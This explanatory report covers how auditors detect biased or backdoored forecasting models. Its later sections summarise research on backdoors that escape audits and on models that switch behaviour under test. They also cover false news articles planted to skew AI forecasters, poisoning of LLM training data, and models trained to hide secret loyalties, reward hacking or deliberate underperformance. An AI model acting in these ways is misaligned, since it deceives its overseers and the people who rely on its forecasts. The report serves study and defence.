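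Even if the auditor searches a million groups, the cut-off rises only to about 5.5. But the auditor has to define the groups using information that was available before the outcomes, because selecting forecasts by their errors makes any model look biased. Among 1,000 unbiased forecasts, the 20 that fall furthest below the outcome have an average error of about −24, which looks worse than the planted bias.

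Multicalibration makes this search systematic. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed it to reduce discrimination by prediction models. Someone first specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap. The model is multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every forecast probability v:

share of cases in S with forecast v in which the event happens ≈ v

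Ordinary calibration only requires forecast probabilities to match observed frequencies across the whole population. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of flooding to equal numbers of coastal and inland towns, and 40% of the coastal towns and 20% of the inland ones flood. The forecasts are calibrated overall but wrong for both groups, and the model would fail a multicalibration test that included those groups.

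*Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration, which requires the forecasts in each group to be right only on average. The tests in the table check for multiaccuracy. Some groups, such as "stormy", have no sharp boundary. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) uses a version of multicalibration that would suit them, because it lets a case belong partly to a group.

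An auditor can train a second model to predict the first model's errors from information available at the time of each forecast, rather than check every group in turn. The 2017 paper proved that an algorithm that can efficiently learn even weak patterns of this kind is enough to make a model multicalibrated with a similar amount of computation. Whoever runs the model can therefore correct the forecasts for each biased group the search uncovers. This becomes harder when the outcome has many categories, and *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes full multicalibration as practically infeasible with more than a few.

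The auditor should confirm any apparent bias on forecasts that were not used to find it. In the example, the auditor could search one half of the record and run a single test on the other. With ten altered forecasts in each half, z would be about −4.7 in both, which exceeds in magnitude the cut-offs of 3.9 for the search and 1.96 for the confirmation. However, splitting the record leaves fewer cases for each test, so a smaller bias might be missed.

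The search covers only the groups in the collection. If a backdoor responds to an odd sequence of gauge readings, and none of the groups depends on such sequences, a model could pass every test with the backdoor intact.

### A score that predicted the wrong thing

A biased forecast can pass a calibration test because someone chose the wrong outcome to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. At the hospital they studied, the extra-care programme automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

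The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, not the patient's health. It was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients faced more barriers to getting care. Because the score predicted cost accurately, it underestimated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'.

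The bias had a large effect on who got help. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated selection without the gap in health, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model that predicted total cost, and 26.7% under the one that predicted chronic conditions. The cost model was better at finding expensive patients, so a reviewer who compared the models only on that measure might have chosen the more biased one.

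The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as inadvertent, and predicting cost was standard in the industry. The study is therefore evidence of hidden bias in a working system, but not of deliberate bias. Someone who wanted a biased score could deliberately choose cost as the target, and the score would still pass a test of how well it predicted cost.

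The same month, New York regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the score, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The regulators considered the discriminatory results unlawful "whether intentional or not". UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed that the model could predict cost, and that doctors were supposed to use other information too. In the study, however, doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

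A later federal rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs measuring race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The score in the study excluded race but used age and sex, so the rule would probably cover it. A tool with none of the listed inputs might not be covered, even if its target had the same flaw. A court later struck down the wider rule's gender identity provisions, but the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, still finds that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unequal treatment.

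### When the record is too short or unreliable

Even a perfectly chosen group must contain enough cases for an auditor to detect the bias. With 500 groups to search and an error spread of 10 units, an auditor needs about seven altered forecasts for an even chance of detecting a 15-unit bias, and about 61 for a 5-unit bias. The six forecasts that the backdoor altered in the earlier flood model give a z of only about −1.6, even when tested alone.

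Long-range forecasts produce few independent results. An agency that issues a ten-year forecast every year will have 21 completed forecasts after 30 years. But neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten years, so the record covers only three separate decades. One unexpected recession could make half the forecasts look biased.

The recorded outcomes may themselves be false. If someone lowers both a forecast and the recorded outcome by 15 units, the error doesn't change and every test in this section will miss the bias. Epidemic forecasts scored against official counts can have this weakness. Statisticians revise economic statistics for years, so an institution could instead choose the version that makes its forecasts look best. It helps to have an independent measurement, such as the blood tests in the hospital study, which didn't depend on how much anyone had spent on the patient.

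Forecasts that change outcomes can also defeat these tests. In the loan example, a false forecast of default caused the defaults that confirmed it. Obermeyer and colleagues faced the opposite risk, that the care programme had improved the health of patients with high scores so much that their later health was a poor guide to the scores' accuracy. They ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. An auditor of flood warnings could avoid much of the problem by testing forecasts of the river level, which a warning rarely changes, instead of forecasts of the damage.

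### Honest reasons for a biased forecast

A test can show that forecasts are biased, but not that anyone meant to deceive. Honest forecasters may lean one way because errors in the other direction cost more. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann describe this with a number α between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of their formula:

- a forecast that is too low by d units costs α × d;
- a forecast that is too high by d units costs (1 − α) × d.

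If α is 0.5, overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, and the best forecast is the middle of the range of likely outcomes. If underestimating a flood is four times as bad as overestimating it, α is 0.8, and the best forecast is the level the river has an 80% chance of staying below. With an error spread of 10 units, that level is 8.4 units above the middle. Over 1,000 forecasts, this sensible policy would give a z of about 27. The agency should still tell users about the margin.

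*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined 108 professional forecasters of US economic growth, 90 of whom had predicted too little growth on average. Close to 30% of the forecasters failed a test of rationality that treated errors in both directions as equally bad. When the test allowed errors in one direction to be worse, only about 5% failed, which is what chance alone would produce. The forecasters seemed to consider it worse to predict too much growth than too little.

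*Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002), by the same economists, had found a similar result for international organisations. The IMF and OECD tended to overestimate the big economies' future budget deficits. Across several countries, forecast horizons and sets of information, 36 tests rejected the forecasts as irrational if errors in both directions were equally bad, but only seven did if one direction could be worse than the other.

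This evidence is weaker than the drop from 36 to seven suggests. Letting α vary makes a test easier to pass, and the IMF record had only 20 forecasts per country at each horizon. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss real failures in such small samples. They also show that the standard tests can miss even large failures, because the effects of using information poorly and of unequal costs can cancel out.

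A more basic problem is that a rational forecast needn't be honest. A bank that must hold more capital when its VaR is higher also has unequal costs, because overestimating risk costs it money immediately. The formula would fit the bank's self-serving forecasts just as well as it fits a flood agency's cautious ones. An auditor therefore has to ask whose losses the forecaster was trying to reduce.

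The pattern of errors can help test an agency's claim that it is being cautious. If the agency applies the same α everywhere, the share of forecasts that turn out too low should be about the same in every group. In the 1,000-forecast example, about 93% of the 20 altered forecasts are too low, compared with half of the others, so no single α can explain both. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2023) extends this kind of test to many checks and uses a statistical procedure to select the informative ones.

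The agency could reply that costs were different in those 20 cases, perhaps because they involved a river with a hospital beside it. An investigator can then ask for the cost estimates that staff used at the time. In this example the forecasts were too low, whereas staff who feared missing a flood at the hospital would have raised them. That would rule out caution as the explanation, but the agency might still have made an honest mistake.

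## Can a backdoor be found by testing the model itself?

Testers can find some backdoors by examining a forecasting model directly, but most of their methods come from image recognition and have worked poorly on forecasts. Cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors would escape every practical test. Examining the model is still worthwhile because a track record can't reveal a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared.

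### Five kinds of test

| Test | How it works | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Remove records that stand out from the rest, then train again | The training data, often the model's internal values too |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Search for a small change to the input that has a strangely large effect | Usually white-box access |
| Inspecting internal activity | Look for parts of the model that react only to unusual inputs | White-box access |
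| Retraining on trusted data | Train the finished model further on clean records, hoping to overwrite the backdoor | The model file and records known to be clean |
| Screening inputs in use | Alter each live input slightly and see whether the forecast reacts abnormally | Often only black-box access |

Retraining may remove a backdoor without showing that there was one. To look for signs of one, a tester can compare the model's forecasts before and after retraining and examine any input whose forecast changes sharply.

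Forecasting makes several of these tests harder. To reconstruct a trigger in an image classifier, a tester can take each category in turn and search for the smallest change that pushes any picture into it. A category that needs an unusually small change is suspicious. A forecast can take any value, so the tester has no list of categories to work through.

### Thirteen defences adapted to forecasting

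In *TimeGuard*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, researchers in Singapore adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting and tested them on traffic, weather and electrical transformer data. Ten act before, during or after training, and three screen inputs while the model is in use. The attacks they were tested against included BackTime, which poisons training data so that a trigger makes the model forecast a pattern chosen by the attacker.

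A defence can make a backdoor useless simply by ruining the model, so the researchers designed a score that penalises lost accuracy. Let C be the model's error on clean inputs, and P the distance between its triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern. C₀ and P₀ are the same quantities without the defence. Then:

score = ½ × [1 + (1 − P₀ ÷ P) − (1 − C₀ ÷ C)]

Either term in round brackets counts as zero if it is negative. A score of 0.5 means no net gain, and 1 is the maximum. The table gives the results against BackTime on the traffic data, averaged over three forecasting models.

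| Defence | Clean error | Distance to attacker's pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | – |
| Filtering training data (three methods) | 18.6–18.7 | 14.0–15.2 | 0.50–0.54 |
| Reconstructing the trigger (one) | 18.4 | 14.4 | 0.51 |
| Watching training errors (two) | 18.8–19.2 | 14.5–15.9 | 0.51–0.53 |
| Retraining on trusted data (three) | 18.6–18.9 | 18.2–19.7 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Planting a defensive backdoor (one) | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.64 |
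| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.81 |

Six of the ten adapted defences achieved almost nothing. Retraining on trusted data helped only partly. In the original BackTime experiments, models trained on clean data stayed about 36 units from the attacker's pattern on the same traffic data. By that rough standard, retraining undid at most about a quarter of the backdoor's effect. The strongest of the ten, in which the defender plants a second backdoor to counteract the attacker's, undid perhaps 40%. The four defences that helped all need a set of records known to be clean, which can be expensive to assemble.

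The researchers trace the failures to two features of forecasting. The first is that an attacker can poison only some of the series, which dilutes the signs of tampering. BackTime altered 30% of the road sensors, and its trigger covered four of the 12 past readings, so it changed only about a tenth of the numbers in a triggered input. Most of the data is therefore ordinary traffic when a filter judges the whole input at once. Searching for the trigger across all the sensors has the same problem and produces a blurred reconstruction of it.

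The second is that poisoned and clean data soon give similar training errors. Some defences for image classifiers rely on the model learning poisoned examples unusually fast, so that the errors on those examples drop early. In the forecasting experiments, the errors on poisoned and clean windows became nearly the same within the first few passes through the data. Overlapping windows make the two even harder to tell apart, because a window that contains only part of the attacker's pattern is hard to forecast and so doesn't look like an easy poisoned example.

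Screening live inputs worked no better. Against BackTime on the traffic data, the three methods had AUC scores of 0.48 to 0.50, where 0.5 is chance. The best result against BackTime on any dataset was 0.55, for weather. One method scored 0.32 to 0.38 against a cruder attack that used a fixed random trigger. Reversing that method's verdicts would give scores of 0.62 to 0.68, but a defender would have to know in advance to reverse them.

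Screening also slowed the models down. The slowest method took 278 seconds to process 200 traffic forecasts, compared with 2.5 seconds without screening. The researchers consider such delays impractical for real-time systems, but 1.4 seconds per forecast would hardly matter to an agency that forecasts river levels once a day, for which screening's poor accuracy is the bigger obstacle.

### How TimeGuard works, and its limits

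TimeGuard is a way of training a model on data that may be poisoned. It checks each series in each window separately, so the model can still learn from the clean series in a window where others look suspicious. When the researchers removed this feature, the score against BackTime fell from 0.81 to 0.51.

Training begins with the windows that pass two checks:

1. A second model tries to reconstruct the past from the future. BackTime makes a false future follow the trigger, but nothing in the attack makes the trigger easy to work out from the false future. Windows that are hard to reconstruct are therefore suspicious.
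2. Each window is compared with its nearest neighbours. Poisoned windows tend to be unusually alike because they share the attacker's pattern, so the method favours windows that differ from the others.

The forecasting model first trains on this small set, then on a growing share of the data, up to half. A window joins the set only if it differs enough from its neighbours and has a low training error. The method needs no trusted records or knowledge of the trigger, but it took 58% longer than ordinary training.

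TimeGuard did less well on the transformer data. It scored 0.65 against BackTime, about the same as the defensive backdoor, and its error on clean inputs was 14% higher than without a defence. On the traffic data, an attacker who knew how TimeGuard worked and designed the attack to evade it reduced its score from 0.81 to 0.74. To do this, the attacker had to make the poisoned windows less alike, which also slightly weakened the backdoor.

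The researchers acknowledge that TimeGuard may fail if the trigger and the false forecast both resemble common patterns, such as a steady rise. Removing the poisoned windows would then also remove many clean ones. Large shifts in the data over time could also make the comparison between neighbours less reliable.

The score also has a weakness, because a defense can score well by blocking the attacker's chosen forecast even if the forecast users get instead is inaccurate. Against the fixed random trigger, TimeGuard increased the distance between triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 18 to 105 units and scored 0.87. The normal error on this data is about 18 units, so forecasts 105 units from the pattern could also be far from the truth.

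TimeGuard might also make a model worse at forecasting extremes, although the experiments did not test this. Record floods are hard to forecast, so they tend to have high training errors, and TimeGuard leaves out windows partly on that basis. The model's average error on clean inputs could fail to reveal the worse forecasts.

TimeGuard's largest practical limit is that the user has to control the training. A bank can't apply it to a finished model it has bought, and a dishonest contractor would not use it while training the model. It also doesn't show whether the data contained a backdoor.

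### Reconstructing a trigger

A buyer who receives only the finished model can try to work out the trigger. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest on this problem that the European Space Agency ran in 2025. The organisers trained a model to forecast three channels of real spacecraft measurements, then made 45 copies with a different trigger in each. When a copy's trigger appeared in the input, the copy repeated the trigger's shape in its forecast. The agency is considering this type of model for operational use.

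The organisers measured the average gap between each team's reconstruction and the true trigger, as a share of the trigger's range.

| Entry | Average error |
|---|---|
| Blank guess | 0.173 |
| Organisers' own method | 0.150 |
| Winner | 0.044 |

The winning team's error was about three-quarters lower than that of a blank guess, which shows that a tester can sometimes recover a trigger from a forecasting model in considerable detail. But only about half of the 217 teams beat a blank guess.

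The teams also had advantages that a real auditor might lack. They had a clean version of the model and clean data, and they knew how long the trigger was and that the model would copy it into the forecast. The winner exploited this copying by repeatedly replacing its guess at the trigger with the change that guess produced in the forecast. That method would not work on a backdoor whose trigger looks nothing like its effect. The teams had only three channels to search, far fewer than a tester facing hundreds of road sensors. They also knew the models had been tampered with, so the contest did not test whether they could tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

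Kaneko's proof explains why reconstruction can work when a backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned data. To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs a training method that can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples can run the same method and learn the same rule, so a rule too complicated for the defender to learn is also too complicated for the attacker to plant this way. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory.

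Kaneko assumes that the defender already has inputs marked as triggering or not triggering the backdoor. White-box access doesn't supply these examples, and a flood agency would probably have them only after it had discovered an attack.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

An attacker who controls the training has more options than one who only poisons data. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a model from an outside company, which has secretly kept the power to get any loan application approved. They ask whether the company could make this backdoor impossible to find.

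They define "undetectable" by comparison with an honest model. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to give an auditor an honestly trained loan model or a backdoored one. The auditor could be right half the time by guessing. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test does meaningfully better. An efficient test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key. The auditor may have white-box access to the whole model or only black-box access.

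The first result applies to any classifier when the auditor has black-box access. It uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The sender creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The company builds this check into the loan model. If the digits of an application contain a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

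The bank could test billions of applications without finding one that triggers the backdoor. In a simplified version that uses a 256-bit code instead of a signature, an ordinary input has a one in 2^256 (about one in 10^77) chance of triggering it. Even a borrower who has seen several altered applications can't produce a new one without the secret key. An auditor with white-box access might notice the signature check inside the model, but still couldn't find an application that passes it.

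Retraining might not help the bank either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that the standard method of further training leaves it unchanged. But the lack of change would be a clue to tampering, since a normal model changes when trained on very different data.

The second result is stronger because it holds even when the auditor has white-box access, but it covers only two training methods. Both produce small networks with a single hidden layer and begin by drawing many random numbers. The company draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden direction. Shifting an application slightly in that direction reverses the decision. To detect the hidden direction, an auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient method can solve.

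This backdoor is easier to steal. The company makes the same change to every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after can copy the change.

### What the proofs mean for forecasts

The signature result covers models with one numerical output in a fixed range, so it could apply to a forecast of tomorrow's river level. It probably extends to forecasts with many values, since the signature check can override any output, but the paper doesn't prove this. The white-box result covers only classifiers. Its hidden direction reverses the sign of the model's internal total, which turns a yes into a no but would not let an attacker choose a particular river level.

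Live measurements would also make a signature harder to use. The signature depends on the rest of the input, so an attacker would need to know the other readings before altering their own. Noise or rounding could then spoil the signature, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could help it tolerate some damage.

Later research has extended the white-box result, but not to a working forecasting system. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider class of networks, but relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow to be practical. The backdoor-free models it uses for comparison must also contain scrambled code, which few institutions would accept. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to apply the idea to modern neural networks.

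The extension closest to forecasting is *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). It proves a limit on how well any auditor, even one with unlimited computing power, can detect a backdoor in some deep networks with numerical outputs. The networks must start with a fixed layer of random numbers that compresses the input, and a change in that layer's output must produce a roughly proportionate change in the final output. If the layer compresses n input values to m, an auditor's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. For a million input values compressed to 100, this formula gives 1%.

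However, this backdoor lets its owner make a large change to an input while barely changing the output. In a forecasting model, it might hide a real change in the measurements, but only if that change matched the secret pattern. It would not let the owner choose a false forecast.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the two white-box backdoors from the 2022 work. Someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the owner's. The backdoor is hidden, but it gives its owner no special power, and a model without a backdoor would be nearly as dangerous to the bank if it were vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

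### Do the mathematical assumptions still hold?

All of these proofs assume that certain problems are too hard to solve efficiently. One of the 2022 white-box backdoors relies on the difficulty of finding very short distances between points in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same difficulty.

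Nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) notes that confidence that they are hard comes from decades of failed attempts to find an efficient method for solving them. According to the survey *Beyond LWE* (October 2026), Chen announced an efficient quantum method in April 2024 but withdrew the claim later that month because two other researchers had independently found an error in it. Another researcher proposed a repair in September 2025, but the survey still treats the kind of break it studies as hypothetical. It also describes progress in 2026 against McEliece, an older encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes rather than lattices.

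If someone found an efficient method for solving lattice problems, auditors could detect the lattice-based backdoor. The signature result would still hold as long as any secure signature scheme remained. Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor would also stay hidden, because their proof that it is undetectable doesn't depend on a problem being hard. However, people other than its owner could then use it.

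### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect an audit can pass it without cryptography. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while the tests were running. This is like a backdoor in reverse, since the signs of a test switch the bad behaviour off.

A model can sometimes detect the tools used to explain its decisions. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, change parts of an input and record how the output responds. The altered inputs often look unlike real cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that decided real cases by race or gender but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. The tools then attributed many of the decisions to irrelevant features. This was a laboratory demonstration with classifiers, but a forecasting model could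 be built to do the same. For example, if a tester raises the reading at one river gauge but leaves the gauges just above and below it unchanged, the readings may not resemble those from any real river.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal values and the records of how its developer built it. This access would make a crude switch easier to find, although the white-box proofs show that even full access to the model has limits.

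The year could be an especially simple trigger for a backdoor in a forecasting model. If the year is one of the model's inputs, any year before the model's delivery must belong to a backtest. A supplier could make the model accurate for those years and biased afterwards, and it would pass any comparison with past outcomes. There appears to be no documented case of this. A tester can check for it by giving the model the same measurements with different years attached. A large unexplained change in the forecast would be a reason to examine the model more closely.

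## What changes when a general-purpose AI makes the forecast?

A general-purpose AI forecasts by reading text, so anyone who can publish a news article may be able to tamper with its forecasts. These systems use large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and also power ChatGPT and Claude. To forecast whether a central bank will raise interest rates in March, for example, a typical system searches the news, reads what it finds and produces a probability with a written explanation. The leading systems do this several times and combine the answers.

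### How good they are, and who uses them

On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. In September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a separate summer comparison, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

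The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion on a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, cautions that tournament placings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

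Governments often need a harder kind of forecast, about what would happen if they adopted a policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions, and that experts think they still trail the top superforecasters on them.

Most of what is known about who uses AI forecasts comes from the companies that sell them. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, one founder says hedge funds are the quickest buyers. Another, from the British company Mantic, says customers use its forecasts in trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation and has worked for the British government. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of human experts.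 Neither source describes a public decision that an AI forecast changed.

Some developers also bet on their own forecasts. FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, has a portfolio of about $100,000 on the betting site Kalshi, and a developer at its rival Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. A company that bets on the questions its customers ask could profit by misleading them, though nothing suggests that either company has.

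### Planted news articles

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether false news can skew AI forecasts. Both assumed an attacker who could publish articles but had no access to the model or its searches. The researchers used private copies of news archives and published no false articles.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested three forecasters built on small open models, using 500 questions with known answers. In one forecaster, a single false article pushed 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% above that mark. Five false articles pushed 74% above it. But five balanced articles on the same topics did the same to 30%, so part of the effect came from giving the model more to read. It made almost no difference whether the false articles were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure website. In one case, the forecast probability that the cryptocurrency company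 Tether would become insolvent rose from 15% to 95%.

Larger models were also vulnerable. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five models from leading developers on questions about share prices, sports, politics and the economy. When given a false article, the models reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that it contradicted, and 74% of such forecasts on other subjects. Rerunning the share-price forecasts without the article reversed 17%.

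The attack barely changed the forecasters' average accuracy. The table shows how often they predicted the direction of a share price correctly.

| Questions | No false article | With false article |
|---|---|---|
| Article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |
| Article pointed the right way | 46% | 86% |
| All | 48% | 52% |

The attacker had to choose a direction before knowing the outcome and was right about half the time, so the gains and losses cancelled out. An auditor who separated the questions by the direction the attacker wanted would see the damage immediately, but only the attacker knows that direction.

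A real system also has to find the article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading commercial systems from their published descriptions and let them search an archive containing one false article per question. The systems found it in about 90% of runs on share prices, versus 17% for a simpler system. On political questions, they reversed 63% and 74% of forecasts that opposed the article. But each archive held only a few thousand short passages, so the article was probably much easier to find than it would be on the open web.

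The models were poor at telling false passages from genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie asked them about one passage at a time, they labelled 98% of the false passages as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The written explanations may be more useful. In the simpler system, 95% of them gave the invented event as the reason for the forecast, so a reader could check whether the event had happened. The noise in the GenCast experiments left nothing similar to check.

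### Skewed sources without an attacker

The choice of sources can tilt a forecast even when every article is genuine. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine, 65 of them about control of territory. With only basic market information, the models' forecasts leaned towards Russian gains by an average of 2.0 percentage points compared with the market price. Adding English-language news and other English material raised this to 3.4 points. Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean in all three main models, but did not consistently improve accuracy.

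Khandoga and colleagues also found that when the English material shifted a forecast towards Russian gains, the shift was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only three of the 65 territorial questions ended in a "yes". Most prices therefore probably fell, and an upward shift from any source would usually have looked wrong.

Nobody appears to have intended this lean, but a supplier could produce a covert one by picking the sources.

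### Bias from training

A lean could also come from the model itself, but the best-known experiments on this measured what models write, not the probabilities they forecast.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The backdoor failed with 100 of these documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

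The result suggests that a huge training set dilutes a backdoor less than one might expect. But it does not show that 250 documents could bias a forecast. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

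A model can also acquire a trait from another model's output, even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats more often than it did before this training.

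When Nief and colleagues repeated this with wolves, the share of one student model's answers that mentioned them rose from 9% to as much as 50%. It reached only 13% when they removed a standard instruction that had been present during training, and the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits too. A company that trained its forecaster on another model's output might therefore give it a bias that no inspection of the text would reveal. This is conjecture, because preferring an animal is very different from giving biased probabilities.

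A developer could deliberately train a bias into a general-purpose model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to them. One behaviour resembles a conditional bias, because the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. A model with a secret loyalty might also skew its forecasts about a war, but the benchmark tested conversation and did not measure forecasts.

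### Consistency checks

An auditor can find some errors in an AI's forecasts before the outcomes are known by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives a 0.62 probability that a bank will fail this year and, asked separately, a 0.48 probability that it will not. The two should add up to 1, but their sum is 1.10. Someone who trusted both figures would pay 62 cents for a ticket worth €1 if the bank fails and 48 cents for one worth €1 if it survives, and would lose 10 cents either way.

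Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this guaranteed loss into a score. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, then:

score = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

A consistent pair of forecasts scores 0, and a pair fails if it scores 0.01 or more. The bank forecasts score 0.0103, so they narrowly fail. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, so their total is also off by 0.10, but they score 0.057 because the same gap counts for more when a forecast is near 0 or 1.

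Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 on ten rules that consistent forecasts must follow. One rule is that the chance of a flood, multiplied by the chance that a bridge closes if there is a flood, must equal the chance that both happen. Models that broke the rules less often also tended to forecast more accurately, and for some rules the correlation was above 0.9. But correcting a model's inconsistencies did not make it more accurate.

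A forecaster can be biased and still pass a consistency check. If the bank's true chance of failure is 0.50 and the model gives 0.62 for failure and 0.38 for survival, the score is 0 because the two forecasts sum to 1. The rules require only that the forecasts be compatible with each other, so inaccurate forecasts can satisfy them as well as accurate ones. A planted article about the bank's collapse could also pass if it raised the failure forecast and lowered the survival forecast by the same amount.

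The checks are better at exposing a lean towards "yes". If a model leans towards "yes" however the question is worded, its forecasts for an event and its opposite will add up to more than 1. Lu and Zhang found a lean towards "yes" in a small model whose average forecast rose from 0.33 to 0.49 when it could read the news, although only 15% of the events happened.

### Audits for hidden objectives

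In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit flaws in the way it was scored and to hide this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams succeeded. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

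AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so researchers can repeat the game many times. The investigator questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which has the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58%.

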